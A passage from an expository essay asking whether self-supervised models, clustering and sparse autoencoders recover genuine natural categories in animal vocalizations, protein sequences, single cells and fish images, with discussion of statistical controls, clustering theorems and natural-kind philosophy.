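Some models cannot represent such calls at all. A digital recording captures only pitches up to half its sampling rate. AVES, a model discussed below, uses audio sampled 16,000 times per second, so it loses everything above 8 kHz. The training data for another model, Perch 2.0, excludes all bat recordings because the model's spectrograms could not show bat calls.

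Distances between spectrograms can mislead too. Sainburg and colleagues point out that two calls that have the same shape but differ in pitch by a quarter of an octave may look unrelated when a program compares their spectrograms cell by cell, even if an animal would treat them as the same call.

### Birdsong syllables and human labels

Sainburg and colleagues analysed about 400 hours of sound from 29 species, containing more than 3 million units. They mostly used UMAP to reduce each spectrogram to two numbers. For 20 common syllables of Cassin's vireo, a North American songbird, the silhouette score for the hand-labelled types was 0.25 on the spectrograms and 0.77 after UMAP. The lower score is a better guide to how far apart the sounds are, because UMAP can exaggerate gaps.

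The team compared clusters in three sets of birdsong with hand-labelled syllable types. They made the clusters with k-means and with HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. The table gives the normalized mutual information (NMI) between the clusters and the labels.

| Method | Bengalese finch, first set | Bengalese finch, second set | Cassin's vireo |
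|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on spectrograms | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| k-means after UMAP | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| HDBSCAN after PCA | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| HDBSCAN after UMAP | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

These are good matches, mostly because the birds' syllable types are distinct. Even k-means on the spectrograms reached at least 0.81, although the team gave it the correct number of clusters. HDBSCAN was not given that number, so its scores are better evidence that the types are distinct.

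Where the clusters disagreed with the labels, they often split one labelled type into several. Sainburg and colleagues used the order of syllables in Bengalese finch song to test whether these splits were meaningful. They built one model of song order from the human labels and another from the finer clusters, then compared how well each predicted the sequence of human labels. The model built from the clusters did better in 13 of 15 birds, even with a penalty for complexity and a test that favoured the human labels.

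The finer clusters therefore contain information that the human labels miss, but they are not necessarily separate syllable types. People pronounce the vowel in "day" and "way" slightly differently because of the consonant before it. A finch's syllable might likewise vary with the syllables around it, and the variants would then predict the order of syllables in the song even if the bird doesn't treat them as different units.

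Other species' calls formed fewer clusters. To compare species without labels, the team used the Hopkins statistic:

$$H=\frac{\sum_i w_i^d}{\sum_i u_i^d+\sum_i w_i^d}$$

Here $w_i$ is the distance from a real call to its nearest neighbour, $u_i$ is the distance from a randomly placed point to the nearest real call, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. A value near 0.5 means the calls are no more clustered than random points, and near 0 means they form tight groups. Across 289 individuals, songbird vocalizations were significantly more clustered than those of mammals. The comparison is only suggestive, because the team calculated the statistic after UMAP, and because some datasets came from single animals in soundproof chambers and others from many animals in the wild.

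In human speech, consonants tended to occupy different regions of the UMAP space, but the sounds varied smoothly from one region to the next. English speakers still hear separate consonants, so listeners may perceive distinct categories even when the sounds form a continuum.

### The missing mouse call types

Male mice make ultrasonic calls when they court females. Researchers commonly sort these calls into types to compare strains, genetic mutations and social situations. Goffinet and colleagues tested whether the types exist as separate groups.

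They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two parts. An encoder turns a spectrogram $x$ of 16,384 pixels into a probability distribution over 32 numbers, $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the spectrogram from them. Training reduces the loss

$$\ell=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right]+D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution, $q$, departs from a fixed bell-shaped distribution, $p(z)$. Penalizing this departure discourages the model from storing more detail than it needs, and the model used only five to seven of the 32 numbers. It was trained without call-type labels, so a match with the known call types would have counted as a recovery.

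The main comparison used 14,270 syllables from one zebra finch and about 15,700 calls from one mouse. The finch's syllables formed six clear clusters, but the mouse's calls formed a single mass. Since a two-dimensional map could have hidden the gaps, the team also tested the full embeddings:

- Separation. They clustered each animal's sounds and compared the silhouettes with those of artificial data drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud. The mouse calls were more clustered than the artificial data, but closer to it than to the finch syllables. The result was similar for any number of clusters from two to 12.
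- Repeatability. They fitted clusters to separate parts of the data and checked whether the results agreed. Agreement was nearly perfect for six finch clusters. For the mouse, it was much worse with any number above two.
- Gaps. They looked for chains of real calls leading from one kind of call to a very different one. Even the most dissimilar mouse calls had fairly smooth chains between them, while the finch syllables did not.

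The finch result makes this failed recovery more informative than a single-cell model's failure to separate cell types. A VAE's loss pulls all its embeddings towards one central cloud, which could blur the gaps between groups, but the finch syllables stayed apart under the same loss. The model had also captured most of what the older software measures, since its embeddings explained 64–95% of the variation in standard measurements such as pitch and duration. Measurements from MUPET, a popular program for sorting mouse calls, produced even weaker clusters than the VAE did.

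The finch result depended partly on human judgement. The team first found 14 well-defined clusters, then removed eight that contained wrongly cut syllables. They were probably right to remove them, but the eight clusters show that a program's repeated mistakes can form clusters as neat as those of real syllables. The remaining six describe the song of one bird, not a set of syllables common to all zebra finches.

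Using UMAP on other recordings, Sainburg and colleagues also found that mouse calls formed a single cluster. But in a sequence of 1,590 calls, shorter and quieter ones were more common towards the end.

The older call types may therefore be convenient divisions of a continuum, like "short", "medium" and "tall" for height. They can still reveal real differences. If one strain makes more short, low calls than another, it will probably do so wherever researchers set the boundaries. Claims about how many call types a mouse has, or about the grammar that links them, are much less reliable because they can change with the boundaries. Goffinet's team set MUPET to 10 clusters, the minimum it allows, so it would have divided the calls into ten types even if they formed a continuum.

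The team also cautions that other strains may have distinct call types, that occasional intermediate calls could fill real gaps in a very large dataset, and that mice might hear categories in a continuous range of sounds, as people do with consonants.

Researchers still use prior knowledge to set the number of call types. *Unsupervised discovery of family specific vocal usage in the Mongolian gerbil* combines a VAE with clustering and uses 70 clusters, partly because of what biologists already knew about how many call types gerbils have. A match between the number of clusters and the accepted repertoire size would therefore be weak evidence that the accepted size is correct.

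### Individuals and species without labels

Mouse identity was easier to recover than mouse call types. Goffinet and colleagues compared the whole range of calls in 118 recording sessions from 36 mice. The sessions fell into two groups by genetic background, and within these groups nearly all sessions from the same mouse lay close together. An animal can therefore use a continuous range of calls in a distinctive way without having discrete call types.

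Sainburg and colleagues found that UMAP separated individuals much better in some species than in others. The silhouette score was 0.62 for the contact calls of zebra finches and 0.38 for the "coo" calls of macaques, but slightly negative for young fruit bats (−0.08) and marmosets (−0.06). All four scores were higher than with shuffled labels. The bats' calls overlapped heavily, but each bat's calls still tended to occupy their own region.

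Species also separated fairly well. Calls from 11 North American bird species had a silhouette of 0.38 after UMAP. Echolocation clicks from two species of beaked whale formed distinct clusters, with a silhouette of 0.40, even though their frequencies are very similar.

### Large sound models

Hagiwara (2022), in *AVES*, trained a larger model by masked prediction on 360 hours of recordings. Sound has no ready-made set of units to predict, so Hagiwara used k-means to group short slices of sound into 200 clusters, based on a standard numerical description of each slice. The model learned to predict the cluster of each hidden slice, and Hagiwara then repeated the process with clusters from the model's own embeddings. Hagiwara used people's labels of the recordings to select animal sounds, but not as training targets.

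He tested AVES on BEANS, a benchmark from Hagiwara, Hoffman and colleagues (2022). The table shows accuracy on four tasks. The simple classifiers are classical methods such as logistic regression, and the fourth column gives the best result from a network previously trained on labelled sounds.

| Task | Categories | Best simple classifier | Best label-trained network | AVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
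| Marine mammals | 32 species | 0.870 | 0.847 | 0.879 |
| Birds | 264 species | 0.156 | 0.583 | 0.598 |
| Dogs | 10 individuals | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.950 |
| Fruit bats | 10 individuals | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.748 |

AVES performed best on all four tasks, but Hagiwara fine-tuned it on the labels for each one, so these results do not count as recoveries of known categories. Only the bird task clearly required more than a simple classifier. The only evidence from AVES before fine-tuning is a t-SNE map in which related animals appear close together.

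Replacing the additional animal sounds in the training data with the same amount of randomly selected audio also made little difference to performance. In *Exploring bat song syllable representations in self-supervised audio encoders* (2024), models trained on human speech separated the syllable types of bat song better than AVES did. The speech models were trained on 960 hours of audio, which may explain their advantage. A model can separate animal sounds using general acoustic patterns, without having learned anything specific to animals.

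Models trained on species labels have since outperformed self-supervised ones. *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on 1.5 million recordings with labels for 14,597 species. A linear probe on its fixed embeddings averaged 0.838 on the BEANS classification tasks, while the fine-tuned AVES averaged 0.817. Both averages also include one test on everyday sounds and one on spoken words.

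The gap is smaller for Bird-MAE, the model introduced in *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025). BirdSet, a benchmark of field recordings, tests how well models rank the right species above the wrong ones. On one measure of this, Perch 2.0 scored 0.908 and Bird-MAE 0.886. On another, Bird-MAE scored slightly higher than Perch 2.0 after fine-tuning (0.440 against 0.431) but lower without it (0.409). One of the BirdSet datasets was used in tuning Bird-MAE, which may have raised its scores.

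van Merriënboer and colleagues tried several self-supervised methods themselves, and none consistently beat training on labels. They suggest that sound archives may be too small, since a leading image model learned from 142 million pictures, and that researchers may not yet have found the right alterations for animal sounds. Labels that distinguish thousands of species may also be unusually good training targets. When the team used broader labels, the embeddings transferred less well to new tasks.

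This ranking shows that current self-supervised models don't separate species as well as a model trained on species labels. It isn't evidence against species as natural categories, and Perch 2.0 even offers some evidence that the labels reflect more than convention. Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025) found in *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks* that, with a few labelled examples, the model's embeddings generally did better than those of AVES and other models on marine sounds, though it had trained on almost none. Distinctions learned mostly from birds would be unlikely to help with whales if they were arbitrary.

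A model's success at identifying species is weak evidence that it can identify call types. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification of Bird Species* (2026) notes that the two tasks rely on partly different features of a sound, with duration and timing mattering more for call types, and that call types lack an established benchmark. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026) likewise reports that existing animal-sound models do well on familiar tasks but poorly on a broader set.

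### Recognising the recording instead of the animal

A recording also picks up background noise, and the place and the microphone affect how it sounds. Suppose a researcher records ten birds, each in its own territory, and one territory is beside a stream. A model could identify that bird from the sound of the water. If the researcher splits the recordings at random into training and test sets, the sound of the stream will be in both, and the model could score perfectly on that bird without using its voice. This is the same problem as batch effects in cell data.

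Some training tasks reward such shortcuts. Perch 2.0 was trained on species labels and also on a self-supervised task, identifying which of 1.5 million recordings a five-second window of sound came from. Two windows from the same recording usually contain the same animal, but they also share a microphone and a background, and any of these helps with the task. The BirdSet results are some evidence that species recognition does not depend only on these shortcuts, because BirdSet's field recordings differ in kind from the single-animal recordings that made up most of the training data.

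Individual identity is more easily confounded with recording conditions, because researchers may have recorded each animal only once or in only one place. In 2019 Dan Stowell and colleagues used altered recordings to test programs that identify individual birds, and confirmed that such confounds could arise in conditions like those of earlier studies. The high scores of simple classifiers at identifying ten dogs could therefore be due to distinctive voices, other differences between the recordings, or both. Shuffling the labels would not show which explanation is correct.

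One useful control is to train the same readout on the stretches between calls. If it still identifies the animal, the background alone is enough to distinguish the animals. Another is to combine one animal's call with another animal's background and test which of the two determines the model's prediction. A better control is to record every animal in several places and test on a place left out of training. Goffinet's mouse sessions took place on different days, which guards against noise specific to one session, but not against a difference in equipment or surroundings that lasted throughout the study.

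### Playback as an independent test

In a playback experiment, researchers play sounds to animals and observe their reactions. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler published a famous playback experiment with vervet monkeys in 1980. They played recorded alarm calls when no predator was present. The monkeys tended to run into trees after a leopard alarm, look up after an eagle alarm and look down after a snake alarm. They responded to each call type differently and appropriately, so the distinction between the types does not depend on human hearing alone.

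Playback could also show whether mice hear distinct types within their continuous range of calls. A VAE's decoder can generate spectrograms intermediate between those of two real calls. Researchers could convert these into a series of, say, 11 equally spaced sounds. They would play the first sound until the mice stopped reacting, then play one of the others. If the reaction returned gradually as the sounds became more different from the first, there would be no sign of a boundary. If it returned abruptly between the fifth and sixth sounds, the mice would probably be dividing the range into two categories. The researchers would then check that mice distinguish two sounds on opposite sides of the boundary more readily than two equally different sounds on the same side.

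A lack of reaction would be harder to interpret, since a mouse may hear a difference without reacting to it. Researchers would also need calls from many mice and recordings, or the mice might be reacting to a peculiarity of one recording. Even if mice did hear categories, the boundaries might not be where programs such as MUPET put them.

Swamp sparrows show that such boundaries can exist. Goffinet and colleagues cite research in which gradual changes in syllable length produced categorical responses in the birds' behaviour and brains. Sainburg and colleagues add that regional populations of songbirds can differ in how they divide notes into categories, much as speakers of different languages divide speech sounds differently. One population could therefore perceive a call type that another does not, so a playback test should use listeners from the same population as the singers.

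## Whether researchers' choices produce the match

In a playback experiment, the animals show which sounds they treat as the same. In most other studies of recovery, people decide what counts as the same, and they make many smaller decisions before reaching a score. A sceptic can argue that these decisions are enough to explain the matches. A set of objects can be grouped in far more ways than anyone could examine, a large model's embeddings fit many of those groupings, and researchers stop looking once they find one they recognise. The match would then depend more on how researchers searched than on which categories exist in nature.

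### Two theorems about grouping

The physicist Satosi Watanabe gave the argument a mathematical form in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969). Suppose that two objects are similar to the extent that they share properties, and that every possible set of objects counts as a property, namely the property of belonging to that set. With $n$ objects there are $2^n$ sets. The number of sets that contain two particular objects is

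$$2^{\,n-2}$$

because each of the other $n-2$ objects can be either in or out. This number is the same for every pair. Two swans and a duckling form eight sets, and any two of the birds share exactly two of them: the set of just those two and the set of all three. By this count a swan is as similar to the duckling as to the other swan, which is why Watanabe called the result the ugly duckling theorem.

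The theorem shows that any measure of similarity must give some properties more weight than others, but some weightings may still be better than others. Knowing that an animal has feathers helps to predict whether it has a beak and lays eggs, while knowing that it is either this swan or that duckling helps to predict almost nothing else. A model trained to predict hidden data therefore learns a weighting, and nobody has to choose it property by property. But people still choose the data, and a model that predicts photographs of galaxies will weight properties differently from one that predicts the motions of their stars.

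Jon Kleinberg's *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) concerns programs that take the distances between objects and return groups. He considered three conditions that such a program might reasonably meet:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number, as in a change from miles to kilometres, leaves the groups unchanged.
- Richness: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
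- Consistency: the groups stay the same if objects in the same group move closer together and objects in different groups move further apart.

No program can meet all three. Richness requires that some set of distances lead the program to put every object in its own group. Increasing any of those distances only moves separate groups further apart, so the result stays the same by consistency. Any other set of distances can be multiplied by a number large enough that each distance exceeds its counterpart in the first set. The program must then put every object in its own group again, and scale invariance means it must do the same for the original distances. It therefore gives this result whatever the data, which contradicts richness.

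Every clustering program violates at least one of the theorem's conditions. Many violate richness by requiring the user to set the number of groups, and others violate scale invariance by using a distance threshold. Researchers choose these settings, but the theorem doesn't imply that they invent the resulting groups. When groups are far apart, as with the zebra finch's syllables, a wide range of settings produces the same groups.

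Consistency can also seem unreasonable. Suppose that four objects, A, B, C and D, are all 1 apart and a program puts them in one group. If A moves to within 0.01 of B, and C to within 0.01 of D, while the other distances stay at 1, no distance inside the group has grown. Consistency then requires the program to keep a single group, although most people would now see two pairs.

### Labels as a standard of truth

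Both theorems concern the groupings a program could return. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2017), by Leto Peel, Daniel Larremore and Aaron Clauset, examines the labels used to judge those groupings. Researchers often test programs that find groups in networks by comparing the results with known facts about the members, such as which club they joined. One common test uses a network of friendships in a karate club that later split in two. A standard statistical model finds two good ways to divide this network. One follows the split, and the other separates a few well-connected members from everyone else. A program that returned the second division would score badly, even though that division also reflects a real pattern in the friendships.

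Peel and colleagues also prove that different groupings can generate the same network, so no program can always recover the grouping that produced it. Another of their theorems shows that all programs have the same average score across all possible problems. This second result has the same weakness as Watanabe's theorem, since most of those problems look nothing like the ones found in nature. The karate club is the better argument. It shows that a low score may come from a poor program, from labels that have little to do with the data, or from labels that describe a different aspect of it. Even when the score is high, another grouping might have fitted just as well.

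The labels may depend on earlier software too, as they do for many cell types. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) describes how computer predictions help to decide whether a genetic variant goes into a database as harmful, and how developers then test new programs against that database. Of the 174 prediction tools in the review, 64% use evolutionary conservation, the tendency of important positions to stay the same across species. A self-supervised model never trains on these labels, but one that has learned conservation from sequences could still match them partly because conservation helped to set them.

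### Counting the choices

The table gives a modest set of options for a hypothetical study that clusters protein embeddings.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data | With or without near-duplicates | 2 |
| Layer | Any of six | 6 |
| Pooling | Average over the sequence, or the largest value | 2 |
| Readout | k-means or another clustering program | 2 |
| Number of clusters | Five settings | 5 |
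| Reference classification | SCOP or CATH | 2 |
| Level of the classification | Four levels | 4 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 1,920 possible analyses. With 32 layers, as in Evo 2, there would be 10,240.

Suppose the adjusted Rand index (ARI) for such an analysis is typically 0.30, and incidental details shift it up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher who settles on one analysis in advance should expect 0.30. The best of 20 independent analyses would average about 0.39, and the best of 1,920 about 0.47. Real analyses share data and embeddings, so 1,920 of them would behave like a much smaller number of independent ones, but the best score would still be inflated. A researcher can inflate the score in the same way without running every analysis, by changing the layer or the number of clusters until the map looks right.

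Researchers can legitimately try several options, as Goodfire did with the layers of Evo 2. But choosing an option and scoring it on the same data inflates the score. Researchers can avoid this by making every choice on one part of the data and reporting the score on another.

### How many matches chance can supply

Sparse autoencoders make the search much larger. Suppose an autoencoder has 10,000 features and a database has 400 annotations. Testing every feature against every annotation takes 4 million comparisons. If one comparison in 100,000 gives a convincing match by chance, the search will produce about 40 false matches. If those matches were scattered at random, the model would appear to have recovered about 38 of the 400 annotations.

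Testing on held-out data removes nearly all of these false matches. If researchers test the 40 pairs on new proteins, each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing again, so the expected number that pass is 0.0004. Even if the second test passed one false match in 100, the expected number would be only 0.4. This assumes that the new proteins are not close relatives of the old ones.

Some matches recur in held-out data even though training did not produce them. For example, a feature that is active at every cysteine, one of the twenty amino acids, will partly match the annotation "disulfide bond" in any set of proteins, because a disulfide bond links two cysteines. A network with random weights can have such a feature, because it receives the same amino-acid letters as a trained one. Researchers can measure how common these matches are by repeating the whole search on a random network. If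 the trained network gave 2,000 matches and the random one 500, training would account for roughly 1,500.

Neither control corrects for choices made before training. The held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, and the random network receives that collection too. If curators kept one genome for each recognised species, that decision would affect both controls. Testing its effect requires a model trained on data collected differently.

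### What the search found in InterPLM

Simon and Zou ran a search of this kind on a six-layer version of ESM-2. They compared 10,240 features with 433 annotations at five thresholds, or about 22 million comparisons in each layer. They counted a match only if its F1 was above 0.5 in both halves of the data. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer met this criterion, and the features in a single layer matched up to 143 different annotations.

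Chance is a poor explanation for most of these matches. If an annotation covers 1% of amino acids, a feature active at random positions would have a precision of about 1%, so its F1 would be only 0.02 even with perfect recall. To exceed 0.5, it would need perfect recall and a precision above one-third, or a higher precision if its recall were lower. Chance is more plausible for annotations with only a few long domains, where a rarely active feature could reach high recall through a couple of lucky hits. The second half of the data guards against this, but Simon and Zou split the proteins at random, so related proteins could have ended up in both halves.

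The shuffled-weight control is stronger evidence, since it yielded no biological matches. The comparison was slightly uneven, because Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer of the real model and only six for each layer of the shuffled one. From the 20, they kept the autoencoder whose features best matched the annotations in part of the first half of the data. Training 14 more per layer might have improved the shuffled model's score a little, but it is very unlikely that this would have raised the number of matched annotations from zero to the real model's 143.

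The number of matched annotations is a more useful result than the number of matching features. On average there were about 18 matching features for each matched annotation, so the 2,548 features do not correspond to 2,548 categories. The autoencoder had at least 55 times as many matching features as any ESM-2 layer had matching neurons (at most 46 of 320), but it also had 32 times as many features to test. As a share, 25% of its features matched, compared with 14% of the neurons. The autoencoder also matched far more annotations, 143 compared with 15, though some of that gain may also come from testing more features.

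The list of annotations determines what counts as a recovery. Every layer left at least 290 of the 433 annotations unmatched, and across the layers fewer than 20% of features matched any annotation. Simon and Zou asked Claude, a language model, to describe 1,200 features and then use the descriptions to predict how active each feature would be in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.72, and the correlation depended very little on how well a feature matched an annotation. The features therefore include many describable patterns that the database has no name for, and the headline figure leaves them out.

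One experiment shows that some features affect what the model predicts. Collagen, the main protein in tendons, has glycine at every third position. Simon and Zou took three features that respond to this repeat and raised their activity at a single glycine. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places along. Features that respond to any glycine did not have this effect. Searching through labels does not easily explain this result, but the repeat is a much simpler pattern than a protein family.

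A later study shows how the size of a search affects how to interpret its best results. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) compared 40,960 features with 270 short functional motifs, about 11 million pairs. Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that a feature is more active at a randomly chosen amino acid inside the motif than at one outside. Guessing gives 0.5, and the median score of the best feature for each motif was 0.88.

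But 0.5 is the wrong baseline for the best of 40,960 features. The team left out motifs with fewer than 20 annotated amino acids because these might match by chance. For a motif with exactly 20, the best feature would still score roughly 0.75, assuming that the features' activities were independent random numbers. Real features are inactive at most positions, which lowers this figure, while similar activity at neighbouring positions raises it. Testing a random network's features would give a better estimate. The team's comparison with a standard autoencoder, which scored 0.80, supports their claim to have improved the method but doesn't measure the effect of chance.

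One of their features matched 17 motifs, all at the end of the protein chain. It probably responds to something these chain ends have in common, not to 17 separate functions, so counting it as 17 recoveries would be misleading. It is still more selective than a simple marker for the end of a chain, since it was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif at that end and in 39% of randomly sampled proteins.

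### Interpretable features without training

Heap and colleagues found that features from language models with random weights are often about as easy to describe in words as features from trained ones. They tested models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the resemblance was closest in the larger ones.

Part of the explanation is that a random network still represents the same word by the same numbers whenever it appears, and an autoencoder can use this regularity. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word new random numbers, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing, so much of the structure had come from the words themselves. The team also found signs that an untrained network can make its inputs easier for an autoencoder to break into a few active features, but left open how much this contributes.

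These scores missed a difference between the trained and random networks. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random networks did not broaden with depth. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one. Their result undermines the inference from "people can describe this feature" to "the model learned this concept". It is less of a problem for the matches in *InterPLM*, which depended on specific annotations that the shuffled model failed to match.

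### Categories suggested before anyone had labelled them

Controls can show that a match depends on training, but the people running them still know which categories they hope to find. The best reply to the selection argument would be a category first identified using a model, before anyone had labelled it, and later supported by independent evidence. This would count only if nobody had used the category to select the model or its features, and if the evidence came from data the model did not have.

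In 1977, before modern machine learning, Carl Woese and George Fox compared short fragments of ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that makes proteins, from a range of organisms. By this measure, methane-producing microbes were no closer to bacteria than to plants and animals. Two years later Thomas Tornabene and Thomas Langworthy reported that the microbes' membranes contain lipids with a different kind of chemical bond from those of bacteria. Woese and Fox had not used lipids to form the group, which biologists now call the archaea. Researchers' preferences can't easily explain this result, because biologists had previously classed these microbes as bacteria.

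Universal Cell Embedding (UCE), a single-cell model from Stanford University, seems to be a modern equivalent. In *Universal Cell Embeddings* (2023), Rosen, Roohani and colleagues trained it on 36 million cells from eight species without cell-type labels. The model represents each gene by ESM-2's embedding of the protein it encodes, so it can also process species absent from its training data. During training, the researchers hid 20% of each cell's active genes, and the model learned to tell them apart from inactive ones.

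UCE's embeddings recovered familiar cell types such as macrophages. Rosen and colleagues averaged the macrophage embeddings for each of 73 human tissues, and in 53 cases the nearest average belonged to macrophages from another tissue. Chance would rarely produce this, because the collection contained more than 1,000 named cell types. The team also tested UCE on an unpublished atlas of 581,430 cells, which rules out simple overlap with the training data. UCE's overall score on this atlas was 13.9% higher than Geneformer's. The choice of competitor matters, because PCA ranked above UCE in the later clustering benchmark of thirteen models.

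UCE attracted more attention for identifying Norn cells, which produce erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. *Cross-Species Cell Embeddings*, a news summary, presents this as an example of what the model can do, but also notes that biologists had already found these kidney cells by conventional methods in 2023. The category therefore did not originate with UCE. UCE's developers used labelled Norn cells to train a simple classifier on the embeddings, then searched the collection for similar cells in other organs, including the lungs.

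The kidney cells and the proposed cells outside the kidney should be judged separately. For the kidney, the first condition probably holds for UCE's training, which used no labels. It fails for the readout, because the classifier was trained on labelled Norn cells. Earlier experiments provide independent support for the kidney cells, but they also supplied the label, so finding these cells with UCE is a rediscovery.

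UCE predicts that other organs contain cells like Norn cells. Checking whether these cells have the same active genes as Norn cells would not test this independently, because the model received gene activity as input. A better test would be whether the cells in other organs release erythropoietin when oxygen is low. If they did, UCE would have shown that the category extends further than biologists had known.

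UCE appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, according to *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*. The same paper argues that any zero-shot claim needs a full record of the training data, because a test dataset may be included under another identifier. This matters less for Norn cells than for a benchmark score, because unlabelled examples in the training data would not have shown where biologists draw the boundary. They would still make UCE's success with these cells less surprising.

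The missing protein annotations in *InterPLM* are closer to a prediction. One feature is active at a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif in a large family of enzymes. One of the proteins where this feature was highly active had no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, but Simon and Zou then found a Nudix entry for it in InterPro, another database. A second feature led them in the same way to a protein with an unlabelled peptidase S1 domain, which is found in many enzymes that cut other proteins.

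These cases only partly satisfy the first condition. Simon and Zou examined the features because they matched known annotations, and such matches had also guided the choice of autoencoder. The category was already known, and only its application to one protein was new. On the second condition, InterPro is a separate database, but it identifies domains largely by comparing sequences with statistical patterns. ESM-2 received the same kind of sequence, so the two methods agree on the basis of the same kind of evidence. The Nudix box has a published pattern of 23 positions, so a simple text search might have found the missing label.

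Another feature activates at positions beside the binding sites of certain enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Simon and Zou used one annotated enzyme to suggest where these sites might be in related enzymes that lack such annotations in existing databases, but they say this still needs validation. Changing the proposed amino acids in the laboratory and measuring whether the enzyme still binds its sugar would provide the independent data that the other two cases lack.

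If some database entries are incomplete, a few confirmed examples are easy to find among thousands of features, so they don't show how often the method is right. Checking a random sample of cases where a feature disagrees with Swiss-Prot would show what share are missing labels and what share are model errors.

### Rediscovering the anatomy of fish

A controlled rediscovery test withholds known categories during training and then measures whether the learned features match them. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) used the self-supervised image model DINOv3 and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on its embeddings of 56,300 fish images. They tested whether the features matched ten body parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin, in about 4,600 other images where these parts were outlined.

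DINOv3 divides each image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches, so each feature has an activity for every patch. For each body part, the team chose the single feature that best predicted which patches contained it. They scored this feature by average precision. A perfect ranking of the patches scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the fraction of patches that contain the part.

The ten parts had a mean score of 0.61, and nine scored at least 0.3. Parts that covered more patches were easier to recover. The body-part labels weren't used to train either network, so the match can't come from labels in the training targets. It is also unlikely to be due to chance, because there are more than a million patches to test only about 164,000 pairs of features and parts.

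The study has better baselines for everyday scenes than for fish. With 150 kinds of object, the autoencoder averaged 0.32, compared with 0.09 for PCA and 0.03 for k-means with as many clusters as the autoencoder had features. Stevens and colleagues report no such comparison for body parts in their main results, nor one with a random network. The fish images are also more alike than the everyday scenes. If most of them show the fish from the side in the same pose, a feature that responds to one area of the picture could partly match the head or the tail. A baseline that used only the position of each patch would show how much of the score position explains.

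The researchers also used labels to pick ten features out of 16,384, and a biologist who did not already know the body parts would not have had this help. Stevens and colleagues used a type of autoencoder that places more general features first, and their anecdotal impression was that the earlier features were more interesting to browse. A stricter test would give the first 100 features to people who do not know fish anatomy and ask them to outline what each one marks. Researchers could then count how many outlines correspond to body parts and how many to shadows, edges or nothing recognisable. This would measure whether the features help people discover body parts, while the existing test measures whether someone looking for known parts can find them.

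### How much selection can explain

Selection by researchers can explain why reported scores are somewhat too high, why the number of groups matches the reference, and why papers describe only the features that match a database.

Researchers' choices are a poor explanation for large differences between methods tested under the same procedure. For example, ProtT5 beat a comparison of amino-acid proportions by 67 percentage points at finding relatives from the right superfamily. The test had no number of clusters to adjust, and with 10,874 queries, chance would typically shift such a score by less than half a percentage point. Picking the best of several models could add only a few points.

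The method used by Goffinet's team separated zebra finch syllables but not mouse call types, although biologists had accepted categories for both. If the method simply returned what researchers expected, it should have separated the mouse calls too.

Choices made before training are harder to rule out as a cause of the match. All of these comparisons use collections that people assembled, often with the known categories in mind, and none shows what a model would have found in a collection assembled without regard to those categories.

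## Whether the reference categories are natural kinds

A match that survives every control, including a test on a collection that nobody assembled with the categories in mind, would show that a model and a scientific classification group things in much the same way. This would support the natural abstractions hypothesis only if there is some reason to think the categories reflect the structure of the world, which would make them what philosophers call natural kinds. Gold is a standard example of a natural kind, while "animals born on a Tuesday" is a category that isn't one.

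Philosophers disagree about what makes a category a natural kind. The oldest view, essentialism, says that all members of a kind share an internal property, its essence. This works well in chemistry. Water molecules all have the same structure, which explains water's other properties. It works badly for species, whose members don't seem to share any such property. Newer accounts set looser conditions, and a model's recovery of a category is better evidence that the category is a natural kind under some of these accounts than under others.

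### Clusters with a mechanism

Richard Boyd proposed the best-known alternative. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) list many philosophers of biology and the social sciences who have adopted it. In a passage quoted in Slater's *Natural Kindness* (2014), Boyd defines a kind by a cluster of properties that often occur together and by the mechanisms that make them do so. Members can lack some of the properties, so a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. The mechanisms explain why someone who has studied a few tigers can predict what others will be like.

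A model's recovery of a category is direct evidence only that the category's properties cluster. Good predictions require properties to occur together in the data, but the loss doesn't depend on why they do. To find the mechanism, researchers usually have to interfere with it, for example by disabling a gene thought to keep a cell in its type and checking whether the cell's other properties change. Boyd also held that successful predictions always depend on categories that fit the world's causal structure. If he was right, a model's success on new data is indirect evidence that some mechanism exists, but it doesn't identify which one.

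### Stable clusters

Slater argues that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary for properties to stay stable. A thermostat with faulty wiring is a mechanism for keeping a room at one temperature, but the temperature will still vary if the power keeps failing. Properties can also be stable without a mechanism that maintains them. Natural selection sometimes favours birds with very small or very large beaks over those in between, which gradually pulls the species apart, but an ecologist can still rely on the species' typical properties for as long as a study lasts.

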